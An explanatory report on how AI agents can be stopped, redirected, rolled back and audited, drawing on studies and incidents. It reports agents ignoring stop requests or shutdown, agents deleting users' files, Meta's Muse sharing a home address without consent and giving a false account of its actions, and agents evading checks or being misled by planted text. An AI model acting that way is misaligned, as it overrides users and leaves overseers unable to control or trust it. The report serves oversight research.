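Other products offer less choice. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and a model reviewer that offered little transparency or control. In ChatGPT's agent mode, users could not set permission rules for the remote browser. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research proposals and found none that fully combined low user effort, precisely defined rules and enforcement that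 doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

These positions are partly compatible, since a user could approve the plan, leave routine steps to a classifier, and still personally approve actions that can't be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show whether an action is reversible. In Anthropic's February sample of nearly a million tool calls from its developer platform, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 300 calls would ask its user two or three times, which is few enough for the user to read each prompt carefully. But the harness would have to recognise those calls in advance, and a command like "make clean && make" looks the same whether it deletes a build folder or the whole project.

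## Can a running agent be stopped, redirected or undone?

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a dinner invitation to ten people and track their replies. The agent has sent three emails. It has also started a background task, a small program that checks the mailbox every minute and copies replies into a shared spreadsheet. The user then notices that the invitation gives the wrong date.

The user can ask the model to stop, end the agent's process (the running program), withdraw its credentials, or try to reverse what it has done. These differ in what they leave running and which of the agent's actions they leave in place, though people might call any of them "stopping the agent".

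| What the user does | The seven unsent emails | The background task | The three sent emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to stop | Stay unsent if the model complies, though a fourth may already be on its way | Continues unless the model also ends it | Stay in the recipients' inboxes |
| Ends the process | Stay unsent, except any that the mail service has already accepted | May continue as a separate program | Stay in the recipients' inboxes |
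| Withdraws access to the mailbox | The mail service refuses to send them | Can't read new replies, but may keep running and can still change the spreadsheet if it has a separate key for that | Stay in the recipients' inboxes |
| Reverses the effects | The agent may carry on sending them | The user can restore the spreadsheet, but the task may change it again | The user can send a correction but can't make anyone unread the invitation |

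In this case the user probably needs to do several of these things, and the order matters. If the user withdraws the agent's access to the mailbox first, the agent can't send the three corrections, so the user has to write them.

### What a stop has to reach

A request to stop reaches the model as more text, and only when the harness next calls the model. According to Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), some harnesses add a new message at the agent's next step, while others hold it until the current turn ends. With the second design, an agent sending ten invitations might not receive the request until it has sent them all.

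Ending the process doesn't depend on the model, but it can miss programs that the agent has started. Joshi tested this on Crewroom, a harness Joshi built, by pressing Ctrl-C, the usual keyboard shortcut for interrupting a program, during a 30-second command. In all three attempts, the harness immediately returned the result "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and took effect. That false record could mislead the model later. This is one developer's test of one harness, but a user of the programming tool Cursor describes a similar problem in the bug report *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*. The agent kept restarting things in the terminal after the user had asked it to stop and then pressed the stop and cancel buttons.

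According to Joshi, a proper stop prevents new tool calls and model requests, withdraws open approval prompts and stops sub-agents. If a prompt stays on the screen, a late click on "Allow" can run the action after the user has stopped the agent. The harness must also handle calls that the stop interrupted. If the process ended while an email was being sent, nobody may know whether it went out, and an agent that later resumes the job could send it twice. Joshi suggests telling the model that the outcome is unknown and that it should check before repeating the action.

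A user can block some of an agent's actions from outside it by withdrawing its credentials. The mail service then rejects the agent's next email whatever the model or the harness does, and the user may not need to be near the computer. Summer Yue could message her agent from her phone but, in a post quoted by SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), wrote that she couldn't stop it from there. Disconnecting the mailbox through her email provider might have been faster than running to the computer. Withdrawing credentials only blocks actions that need them, though, so an agent can still delete files on the computer where it runs.

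Even a stop control that works perfectly may be used too late. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, Claude Code allegedly deleted the files from a developer's machine at an average of about 466 per second. At that rate, a person who took ten seconds to notice and react would have lost more than 4,600 files.

### Which products have a stop control

Staufer and colleagues found documented stop controls for 20 of 30 products. They found none for four others that run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A company whose invoicing agent goes wrong might have to shut down its customer support agents too.

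Five of the 30 products, including the browser agents Comet and Browser Use, also give users little or no way to steer a task once it has started. Because the index relies on public documentation, it doesn't show whether the documented controls also end background tasks.

Stops also seem to be rare when AI systems cause harm. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis. Where someone could in principle have stopped an agentic system but nobody did, the usual obstacle was a lack of technical means. For economic and informational harms, it was more often a lack of legal authority. The 80% may be too high, because incident reports can leave out how an incident ended.

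### Do models stop when asked?

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, June 2026) tested whether agents obey a request to stop in the middle of a task. Each agent had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, then write a summary. After its first or second command, the agent received a notice that the operation had been halted and that it should issue no further commands. The notice appeared either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation.

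| Model | Where the notice appeared | Stopped | Acknowledged the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, later test | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, later test | Command output | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the first 40 trials, the two OpenAI models ran an average of about 2.5 more commands after the notice, essentially the rest of the task. When the notice came in the conversation, they tended to finish the work and then mention that someone had asked them to stop. An agent that did this with the dinner invitations would send all ten before reporting the request.

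A model has good reason to ignore a stop notice in command output, since an attacker could plant one there. Ignoring a stop message in the conversation is harder to excuse. However, the remaining commands were harmless, and Munirathinam notes that an agent may be wrapping up rather than defying the halt if it finishes two of them and reports that it was told to stop. The experiment can't show whether the same models would have continued with destructive commands.

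Munirathinam also built a stop into the harness. A program scanned every tool result for the halt notice and ended the loop when it found one, without asking the model. This worked in 120 of 120 trials with six models, and it never stopped an agent by mistake in 60 trials without a notice. The perfect score follows from the design, because the model gets no chance to continue. The result also comes from a mock task and doesn't cover programs running outside the loop. When stopping was left to the same six models, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its trials, and none of the other five stopped in more than 5 of 20.

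Most of these models are old, and the samples are small. With 20 trials, Gemini's true rate on the server task could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The newest model, Claude Sonnet 5, was among the five that rarely stopped.

More recent studies test stronger models, though not always on the same question. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into the tasks of seven models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and gives the agents a way to verify that a request is genuine. This addresses the ambiguity in Munirathinam's test, where an agent could reasonably doubt that the notice was genuine. Some agents still did not comply, and one reason they gave was that the task took priority.

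*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents stop on their own when an earlier failure makes continuing pointless. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 23% of such cases. When told that a justified stop counted as completing the task, it did so in 79%, but its accuracy on tasks it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%. Twelve of the 13 agents stayed below 50% even with the new instructions. Pressure to finish therefore explains some of the strongest model's failures to stop, but not most of the other agents' failures.

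Agents can also keep working after saying they have finished. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), programming agents sometimes wrote that the code needed no more edits and then edited it anyway. On one set of homework programs, Claude Opus 4.8 did this in 71.7% of the turns in which it said no more edits were needed. The user kept asking for improvements, so the agent was partly following instructions.

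### Changing the task midway

Claude Code users interrupt most often to add context or a correction, so they usually want the agent to continue with a different plan. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested such interruptions on 165 web tasks involving shops, maps, a forum and other sites. About 60% of the way through a task, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake in the request, or withdrew a detail.

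Claude Opus 4.5 did best, meeting the final request in about 55% of tasks where the user added a requirement, compared with 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23% for Mistral Large 3. Opus did about as well when the user corrected a mistake. Agents that never received the correction almost always failed, so Opus was using it. It mattered less when the user withdrew a detail, because the agent's original plan often still produced the right answer. Most successful agents recovered within about ten actions of the interruption.

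The figures don't isolate the effect of changing the task, since these web tasks are difficult even with complete instructions from the start. The models also date from 2025. In one task, agents were comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the journey should start from a place called Randyland. One agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong journey. Another changed the field and had the map recalculate the route.

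Newer models seem to have a similar weakness. *DeskCraft* (2026), a test of work in desktop programs, found that GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 did better when the user gave a specific correction than when an interruption forced them to make a new plan.

Some of the difficulty arises before the agent acts. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues interrupted open-weight models while the models were reasoning about maths and programming problems (*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, 2026, first released in October 2025). When new information arrived late in the reasoning, accuracy fell by up to 60%. In one example, an update changed the minimum score in a programming problem from 0 to 1, and the model went back and forth over whether to believe the update. The researchers call this self-doubt, and it caused roughly 80% of the errors after updates that arrived 30% of the way through the reasoning.

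Models told to hurry sometimes abandoned their reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer. Models forced to answer immediately often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times longer than usual. The researchers also tried adding a short note, written as if by the model, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This eliminated self-doubt on the easier maths problems but helped less on hard maths and programming. The models used no tools, so they had no half-finished actions to clean up. The researchers could not run the same test on closed models, whose interfaces don't let outsiders interrupt the reasoning.

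### Why changing course is harder than halting

The harness can halt an agent by running nothing further. To change course, the agent has to work out which earlier actions conflict with the new request, repair those, keep the useful work and make a new plan. The software around the model can get part of this wrong even if the model understands the change perfectly. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, point out that the old run may still have undelivered output or unfinished work when the new run starts. Their system, RETIRE, first withdraws the old run's permission to publish anything, then lets the new run build on completed work that is still valid.

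In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue that the changes an agent has already made to the world limit how well it can adapt. They divide actions into those that change nothing, those the agent can undo exactly, those it can only compensate for, and those it can't repair at all. Moving an action from one category to another requires changing the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel a booking, rather than improving the model.

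They measure the burden of adapting as the burden of compensating actions plus the work that the agent throws away. They then prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the best point to return to is the step just before the first action that conflicts with the new request and has no exact inverse. Returning there removes the conflict without discarding earlier work that is still good. Suppose the dinner agent looked up the addresses in steps 1 and 2 and sent emails in steps 3 to 5. A new date conflicts with step 3, so the agent should return to step 2, keep the addresses, send three corrections and write new invitations for the other seven guests.

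Zhai and colleagues tried this rule with simulated tools for jobs such as planning an event. A separate model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| How the agent handled the change | Quality score | Completed steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Undid everything and started again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Went back to the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Continued with the new request but repaired nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
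| Ignored the change | 1.99 | 0 |

Going back to the first conflict worked about as well as starting again and wasted far less work. No method worked nearly as well as giving the agent the final request from the start, so stopping it early and giving better instructions may still work better than a clever repair. The main results come from DeepSeek-V3, an older model. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, repairing the conflict raised the score by only 0.03 compared with repairing nothing.

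### Which actions can an agent undo?

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools that agents can use through MCP by how well someone could recover from their effects.

| Class | What recovery is possible | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | None needed, since nothing changes | Reading a database | 333 |
| R1 | Exact restoration | Saving a version of code in a private project | 31 |
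| R2 | An acceptable result at a limited, known cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can delete | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery that needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | 39 |
| R4 | None | Delivering a message to an outsider | 115 |

By this count, 57% of the tools that change anything have irreversible effects. The ratings are drafts prepared with AI help. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them, also with AI help, and left 75 unchanged but moved most of the others to a more serious class. Each tool counts once toward the 57%, however often agents use it, so the figure doesn't conflict with Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible.

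The two classifications differ on email. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as an action the agent can compensate for by sending a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi class it as irreversible. Both can be right, because a second email fixes a wrong dinner date well enough if the guests see it in time, but it can't undo the disclosure of a medical record that the wrong person has already read.

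Using these classes to ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo would not have reduced interruptions in a replay of 1,209 harmless recorded tasks. Waghmare and Sufi's version, which asked before anything in classes R2 to R4, would have produced 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule of asking before every change. The system also treated many outgoing requests as irreversible once the agent had read data, which helped it catch more of the attacks in a separate set of runs.

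### Snapshots

A snapshot is a copy of something, such as a folder, saved before the agent changed it. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring the original exactly. The copy must be complete, whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the changed version.

Restoring a snapshot can also destroy other people's work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, someone else edited it afterwards, and the researchers then tried to undo the agent's change. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all eight cases. A merge, which compares the versions and removes only the agent's change, kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The researchers also found that deleting a database table the agent had created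 deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then looked the same as before the agent started, so comparing only those two states would have made the undo look successful.

Recovery can depend on small details, such as the browser and the type of text box. When the researchers closed a tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost the text when it was in a rich text editor, which many webmail services use. These tests were small and artificial, but they show that an "undo" command doesn't guarantee recovery.

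The agent must also be unable to delete the snapshot. In November 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the files could be recovered only because the file storage service Dropbox kept earlier versions that Claude couldn't reach. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a worse case, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased months of work and left the show unable to air.

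### Delayed and compensating actions

The surest way to let a user take back an email is to delay sending it. A harness can stage an action by preparing it and holding it until the user approves or a set time passes. If the dinner agent had put its invitations in an outbox with a ten-minute delay, the user could have corrected the date before any guest saw it. That delay is fine for an invitation but may not be for a message about a cancelled flight. The stop control also has to cancel emails waiting in the outbox, because if the mail service holds the queue, ending the agent's process won't prevent them from going out.

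When it is too late to hold an action back, the agent may be able to compensate for it. In 1987, database researchers described a method for this called the saga. It pairs each step of a long job with an action that makes up for it, and if the job fails, the system runs those actions in reverse order. An agent that created a shared folder, added a file and emailed the link would first tell the recipients to disregard the link, then remove the file and delete the folder. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply this idea to language models. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the job, and STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of the actions taken.

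Compensating for an action takes new actions, which can fail or cost money. A cancelled booking may carry a fee, and a correction may draw attention to an email that the recipient hadn't opened.

### Rollback systems for agents

Several research systems can return an agent to an earlier point in its work. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment, but keeps a memory of what went wrong so that the agent can try something else. Others cover less, such as WebRollback, which handles browser navigation, and DeltaBox, which restores the files and running programs inside a sandbox. These systems suit programming work, where much of what the agent changes is inside an environment that the harness controls, but they can't retrieve an email the agent has already sent.

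*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents that run all the time manage memory and state, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined and finds that reversing outside effects, such as payments, is rarer still. The vast majority of the systems surveyed kept no list of the decisions someone would need to repair after an agent acted on bad information.

Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier state can also make it repeat actions it has already taken. If the dinner agent returns to the point before it sent any invitations, it no longer remembers the three that went out and may send them again. Waghmare and Sufi cite a system called ACRFence that guards against this by keeping a separate record of irreversible actions, which stays intact when the agent's memory is restored.

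## What must be recorded for an agent's actions to be audited?

Even if nobody stops an agent in time or can reverse what it did, an audit may still establish what happened and whether the user had allowed it. That depends on what the harness recorded as the agent worked. After Muse gave a seller's address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace, every message survived, but people still disagreed about whether the seller had agreed to share the address.

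### The Marketplace case

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, put the AI agent Muse in charge of selling his keyboard. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* that Robb wanted to see whether the agent could spare him some of the bargaining.

Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, describes how Muse answered messages for a seller named Robb. When a buyer named Usman asked whether a keyboard was still available, Muse replied at once, agreed on a price and sent him Robb's home address. Several hours later, Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and messaged to say he was there. Muse answered "yep I'm here!", although Robb was out, and Usman left after 20 minutes. Robb says he knew nothing about the deal or the visit. He first wrote to Usman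 himself a day later.

Nobody disputes that Muse sent these messages. Robb had entered his address as the pickup location. When Muse offered him "Allow One Time" or "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, he chose the latter but expected Muse to ask again before accepting an offer. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that he later went through the activity with Meta and learned that his choice covered a reply template containing the address. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". But Muse wrote to Robb, "I never asked for consent," and said it had wrongly treated the pickup location and his approval of automatic replies as permission to share the address.

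In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) pointed out on 28 September that Robb's screenshots couldn't show whether Muse had overstepped its permission. It is now clear which button Robb pressed, but that doesn't establish what he agreed to.

### The five parts of a verdict

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the verdict an audit should be able to reach as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is the context in which the agent took it, ν is whether it complied with a stated rule, r is who or what was responsible, and σ is the protection against changes to the evidence. An auditor can fill in each part only if the system meets a matching condition.

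| Part of the verdict | Condition | What an auditor would need in Robb's case |
|---|---|---|
| s, the action | Action recoverability | The text, recipient and time of each message |
| c, the context | Lifecycle coverage | The setup of the sale, the approval prompt, and any blocked or repeated attempts |
| ν, compliance | Policy checkability | A rule on sharing addresses, and a record of what Robb approved |
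| r, the responsible party | Responsibility attribution | A link from each message back to the template, the model's decision and the permission |
| σ, the integrity of the evidence | Evidence integrity | Grounds to trust that nobody changed the log |

Action recoverability requires a log to record the details of each action as well as the action itself. A log might show that an agent queried a customer database 50 times but omit what it asked for and what came back. Nian and colleagues therefore measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the log separately from the share of needed fields that the log keeps for each one. If reconstructing a message takes five fields and the log has two, the log's fidelity for that message is 0.4. Robb's case does well here because the conversation itself survives.

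Lifecycle coverage means recording the stages around an action as well as the action itself. Suppose an agent tries to email a customer's details to an outsider and a policy check blocks the message. The agent rewords it, and an employee approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the normal procedure or evaded the check. When a stage is missing from the log, the auditor also can't tell whether it didn't happen or wasn't recorded. The harness could avoid this ambiguity by marking the start and end of each stage.

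The order of events matters in Robb's case. By Muse's account, he gave the pickup location and approved automatic replies in separate steps. If the address was added to the template only after he pressed "Allow Always", he can't have seen it there when he approved the replies.

Meta supplies the model, the harness and the marketplace, so the company responsible is fairly easy to identify, but the part that failed is harder to pin down. The model may have misread the permission, someone may have designed the template badly, or the prompt may have been so vague that a careful user would misunderstand it. A log entry that reads only "Muse sent message" would not show which of these happened.

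Nian and colleagues conclude that no agent system can be accountable unless it can be audited. This follows almost directly from their definition of accountability, which includes being able to determine whether the system complied.

### One missing field

An auditor who checks a log against a rule can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log doesn't contain enough information to decide. Nian and colleagues write the third result as ⊥ and prove a proposition about when it occurs.

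Let π be a rule, and let F_π be the set of fields needed to decide whether the agent followed it. Let S_π be the steps whose records could supply those fields (there must be at least one), and let F̂(s; L) be the fields about step s that an auditor can recover from the log L. Then:

If some field f in F_π is missing from F̂(s; L) for every step s in S_π, then π(L) = ⊥.

If one required field f is missing everywhere in the log, the rule is undecidable however much else the log contains, because deciding it requires every field in F_π.

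Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition is not a deep result. It is also a little too strict for everyday use. If a rule requires approval for emails to outsiders, an auditor doesn't need the approval field for an email to a colleague. But the proposition explains why a huge log can be useless for answering the one question someone has.

In Robb's case, the rule might be "share the user's home address only if the user has approved sharing it". The messages show that Muse shared the address, with whom and when. The critical field is what his approval covered, which an entry such as "user selected Allow Always" doesn't show. The auditor needs the full text of the prompt, the template as it stood when he approved, and an identifier that connects the approval to each later reply. The press accounts quote the two buttons but not the rest of the screen. Meta may well have this record,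 since it reviewed the activity with Robb.

The verdict also depends on the choice of rule. If the rule is that Muse may send Marketplace replies only with permission, Muse complied. This could be all Singleton meant by "no breach of privacy controls", in which case the statement doesn't contradict Robb's complaint. Even a perfect record would show only what Robb saw and pressed, not what he thought he was agreeing to.

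The record should also include the limits of each permission. Muse's permissions can apply to a single task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Without those limits in the log, an auditor can't tell whether an approval for one sale also covered the next. Robb later told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked friends to test it, and he says it gave the address to five of them. To explain why, an auditor would need to know whether his new instruction was in the prompt each time and whether the old permission was still active.

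Muse's confession can't fill these gaps. Agents' accounts of their own actions are often wrong, and Muse has already given at least one false account, when the Inc. writer Jason Aten asked how it had learned about his private messages. Meta denies that it read them without his consent. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tested whether an ordinary Mac program could open the Messages database. macOS blocked access unless the user had granted Full Disk Access, and trying to reach the database through another program triggered another prompt. This supports Meta's denial, but only for the routes Reece tried, which did not include the screenshots Muse used to read Signal messages. Reece thinks Muse made up its first explanation and that it is "really hard to go back in time" to find out what happened. A dated list of the permissions Muse held, and of what it read through each one, could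 have settled the matter.

Research logs have similar gaps. In one 2026 study, researchers replayed existing records of agents' work through a program that checks whether a sequence of actions follows a set of rules. The records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The program caught most attacks, but it also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs, partly because the records didn't show that someone had approved the risky steps. A legal duty to keep logs would have the same weakness if the logs left out information the rules depend on.

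Some rules are hard to check even with a complete log. Nian and colleagues' framework covers only rules that a program can apply mechanically, such as "this tool requires approval". A rule against revealing information that could identify a customer takes judgement to check, because a job title and a town may be enough to identify one person but not another.

### Can anyone change the record?

An auditor also needs to know whether someone could have altered the log. Nian and colleagues define four levels of protection.

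| Level | Protection | What it means for an entry such as "user approved $100" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Someone can change it to $1,000 without leaving a sign |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptographic check protects their contents |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Changing the amount breaks the links to later entries |
| 3 | Signed | An outsider can check the entry without relying on the system that wrote it |

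A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of text. Changing one character of the text produces a different code. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so if someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the value in entry 41. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every later entry. A digital signature makes that much harder, because they would also need the secret key.

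A signed log can still be false, because a signature shows only that an entry hasn't changed since it was signed. If the company that runs the agent also holds the signing key, it could in principle write a new log and sign that. Signing a log after a complaint also can't show whether anyone edited it beforehand. One remedy is to publish hashes of the records on a public ledger, as Agent Flight Recorder, a research system from 2026, can do. If the company later rewrote its log, outsiders could see that the hashes no longer matched.

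The agent must not be able to edit the log. In OpenClaw's collection of add-ons, Nian and colleagues found one that told the agent to change its own memory file, which influences how it behaves in later sessions. Outsiders can also mislead an auditor without touching the log, by planting text that looks like a record. In the replay study, one planted line about where some text had come from stopped a simple check from flagging most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers prevented this by matching each tool result to a call the harness had issued.

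Few systems offer this kind of protection. Among the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two had records that would reveal tampering.

### How much evidence is there?

Nian and colleagues argue that most agent software isn't ready for audits, citing their scan of six well-known open-source projects. Agent Audit, a program that inspects source code without running it, reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

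These findings matter for auditing because a log is hard to trust if an attacker can easily take over the tools whose actions it records. But the scan didn't measure what the projects log, and several of the six are research projects from 2023 and 2024 rather than products that people use now. The total may also include many false alarms. When Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the tool, it classified 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of those came from OpenClaw's deliberate decision to trust its extensions, so the share of false positives could be lower in other projects.

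The evidence that good records add little delay is stronger. Aegis, also from the group, sits between the model and the tools it calls. Before each call runs, Aegis scans the details for signs of danger, applies the deployer's rules, and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record of the call and the decision. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of the calls. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so a user wouldn't notice the delay.

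Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The researchers selected the attacks themselves, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do against a determined attacker. Its records identify the part of the system that made each call, but not always the agents that passed the task along.

Nian and colleagues also tested how much an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. They used a method that slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that an auditor with the keys can estimate which agent wrote each part of a finished text. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test with all the agents' identifiers removed, it attributed only 21.5% to 24.5% correctly, compared with at most 4.2% for the other methods tested.

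This could help if someone has copied an agent's report into an email and the original log has disappeared. But the developer must have switched the method on before the agents wrote anything, and it only reveals who wrote a text, not whether an agent deleted a file or whether a user approved the deletion.

All three tools come from the same research group, which hasn't yet used them together to audit a working system from start to finish. In the meantime, the group proposes that developers publish an "Auditability Card" that answers six questions, one for each of the five conditions and one about what happens when logs are missing. A card for Muse could show users whether the log keeps the text of each approval prompt.

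### Evidence lost inside the harness

Even a log of every prompt and tool call can leave out the cause of a mistake. A harness keeps an agent's information in several places: the context window, the stored history of the session, a long-term memory, and the files or websites the agent is working on. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) argues that many failures happen when the harness moves information between these places, and that ordinary traces don't record what was lost in the move.

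Summarising is the most familiar example. If a summary of the conversation drops an instruction, an auditor can see that the user gave it and that the agent later disobeyed it. To learn why, the auditor needs to compare the user's instructions before and after the summary. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to log that comparison for every summary, with a pointer to the full conversation.

A harness may also merge old notes in the agent's long-term memory, which can remove a note's source. For example, a supplier's email might suggest sending future payments to a new account. If the memory later contains only "send payments to the new account", the agent may treat the supplier's suggestion as the user's instruction, and the auditor can't see where the note came from. A study that Shah and Kathrotia cite found this problem in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each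 stored note with the authority it carried eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

Other evidence disappears when one agent hands work to another or resumes after a crash. If an agent resumes and repeats a $200 purchase, the log shows a genuine approval for both payments, and the auditor can spot the mistake only if the system also counts how many times the agent used that approval. When an agent delegates a task, the log should include the information and permissions the agent passed on, because the sub-agent may never have received the user's limits.

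When the harness restores an agent to an earlier state, text that it has removed can still influence the model. This can happen because the server that runs the model saves time by keeping some of its calculations from earlier text in the KV cache, and it may keep the newer calculations after the harness has gone back. Researchers who tested seven families of open-weight models found that this changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and that rebuilding the cache fixed every case. The removed text was not in the request the model received, so an auditor with a perfect copy of the prompt would still not find the cause.

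Shah and Kathrotia expect this mainly in services that keep a session's cache after someone cancels part of the work. Companies selling access to closed models often don't show customers the state of the cache. In that case, the harness can only log the state as unknown and, after a rollback, resend the whole prompt in a way that avoids reusing the old calculations.

To test their approach, Shah and Kathrotia built a small harness that writes a record at every such transfer. They ran 120 normal jobs and 120 with planted faults, such as a dropped instruction, a reused approval or a cache that the server failed to reset. They compared their records with two simpler kinds of log.

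| What the log contained | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Step that caused the fault identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard events in a run (OpenTelemetry format) | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, using only checks that need no model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The near-perfect result partly reflects the design of the test, since the planted faults were of the kinds the new records were meant to catch. It doesn't show how well the records would work in a commercial product. More useful evidence comes from versions of the log that listed the same events but left out some fields. When Shah and Kathrotia removed the fields that show where each piece of text came from, the share of correctly identified steps fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. The share was 65.0% without the fields on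 approvals and cache state, and 83.3% without the before-and-after comparisons for summaries.

### Finding which agent was at fault

When several agents share a job, the agent that takes a harmful action may not be the one that caused it. Suppose agent A gives agent B a task, and B picks an outside add-on that fetches sensitive data. If the log contains only B's request for the data, B looks responsible. The auditor also needs to know what A asked for and how B came to choose the add-on. Several agents can each contribute part of a bad decision, so the evidence may not form a simple chain from one agent to the next.

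A detailed transcript doesn't necessarily make the cause of a failure easy to find. In 2025, researchers released Who&When, a collection of logs from tasks that groups of agents had failed. The best of their three methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases. That result predates newer methods such as DeFA, from 2026, which works backwards from the failure through a map of which events depended on which. Of the methods its developers compared on Who&When, DeFA was the most accurate at identifying both the agent and the step responsible.

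The 98.3% in Shah and Kathrotia's test isn't directly comparable with the Who&When figure, because their harness recorded the links between events, while methods for Who&When have to infer them from logs that leave out much of this information. An investigator can't use either percentage to predict what the log of a current commercial agent will show.

Mistakes that produce no error message are especially difficult. In one test, agents recovered worst when a tool returned wrong but plausible data, because they trusted it. In another study, of software repairs that passed their tests but left a security hole, the original mistake rarely happened at the step where the agent changed the code. Judges agreed more about the kind of mistake than about exactly when it occurred, and they agreed least when they had only the final file.

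The necessary records may also belong to different companies. The model provider may be unable to link the harness's requests into one session, particularly if the harness runs on the user's computer, divides the work among sub-agents or sends some requests to another provider. The harness can record the whole sequence but not what happened on the provider's servers, and the email service has a record only of which messages arrived. Nian and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes how several parties could reach a joint verdict without any one of them holding the complete record.

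### Privacy, cost and size

An agent's log can be very intrusive. In an essay on agents and privacy, Leathern describes a "verification paradox" in which someone must monitor an agent more closely the more it can do, but monitoring an agent that handles a person's email, bank account and health records means monitoring the person. The log of Robb's sale would also include messages from Usman, who thought he was writing to Robb.

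A log is another copy of data that is already hard to withdraw. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Fortune that a user can disconnect a credit card from an agent, but there is "no taking back" the transactions it has already accessed (Sataua). If the log keeps those transactions, deleting them from the agent's memory won't remove them from the log.

Leathern believes that auditors need the agent's memory, reasoning and decisions, which amount to a detailed model of the user's preferences and relationships. Auditors do need all of this to find out whether someone has been manipulating the agent over time, but they can investigate most complaints with much less. An auditor could examine Robb's case with the approval prompt, the template and the messages about the keyboard, and would have no reason to open his other conversations.

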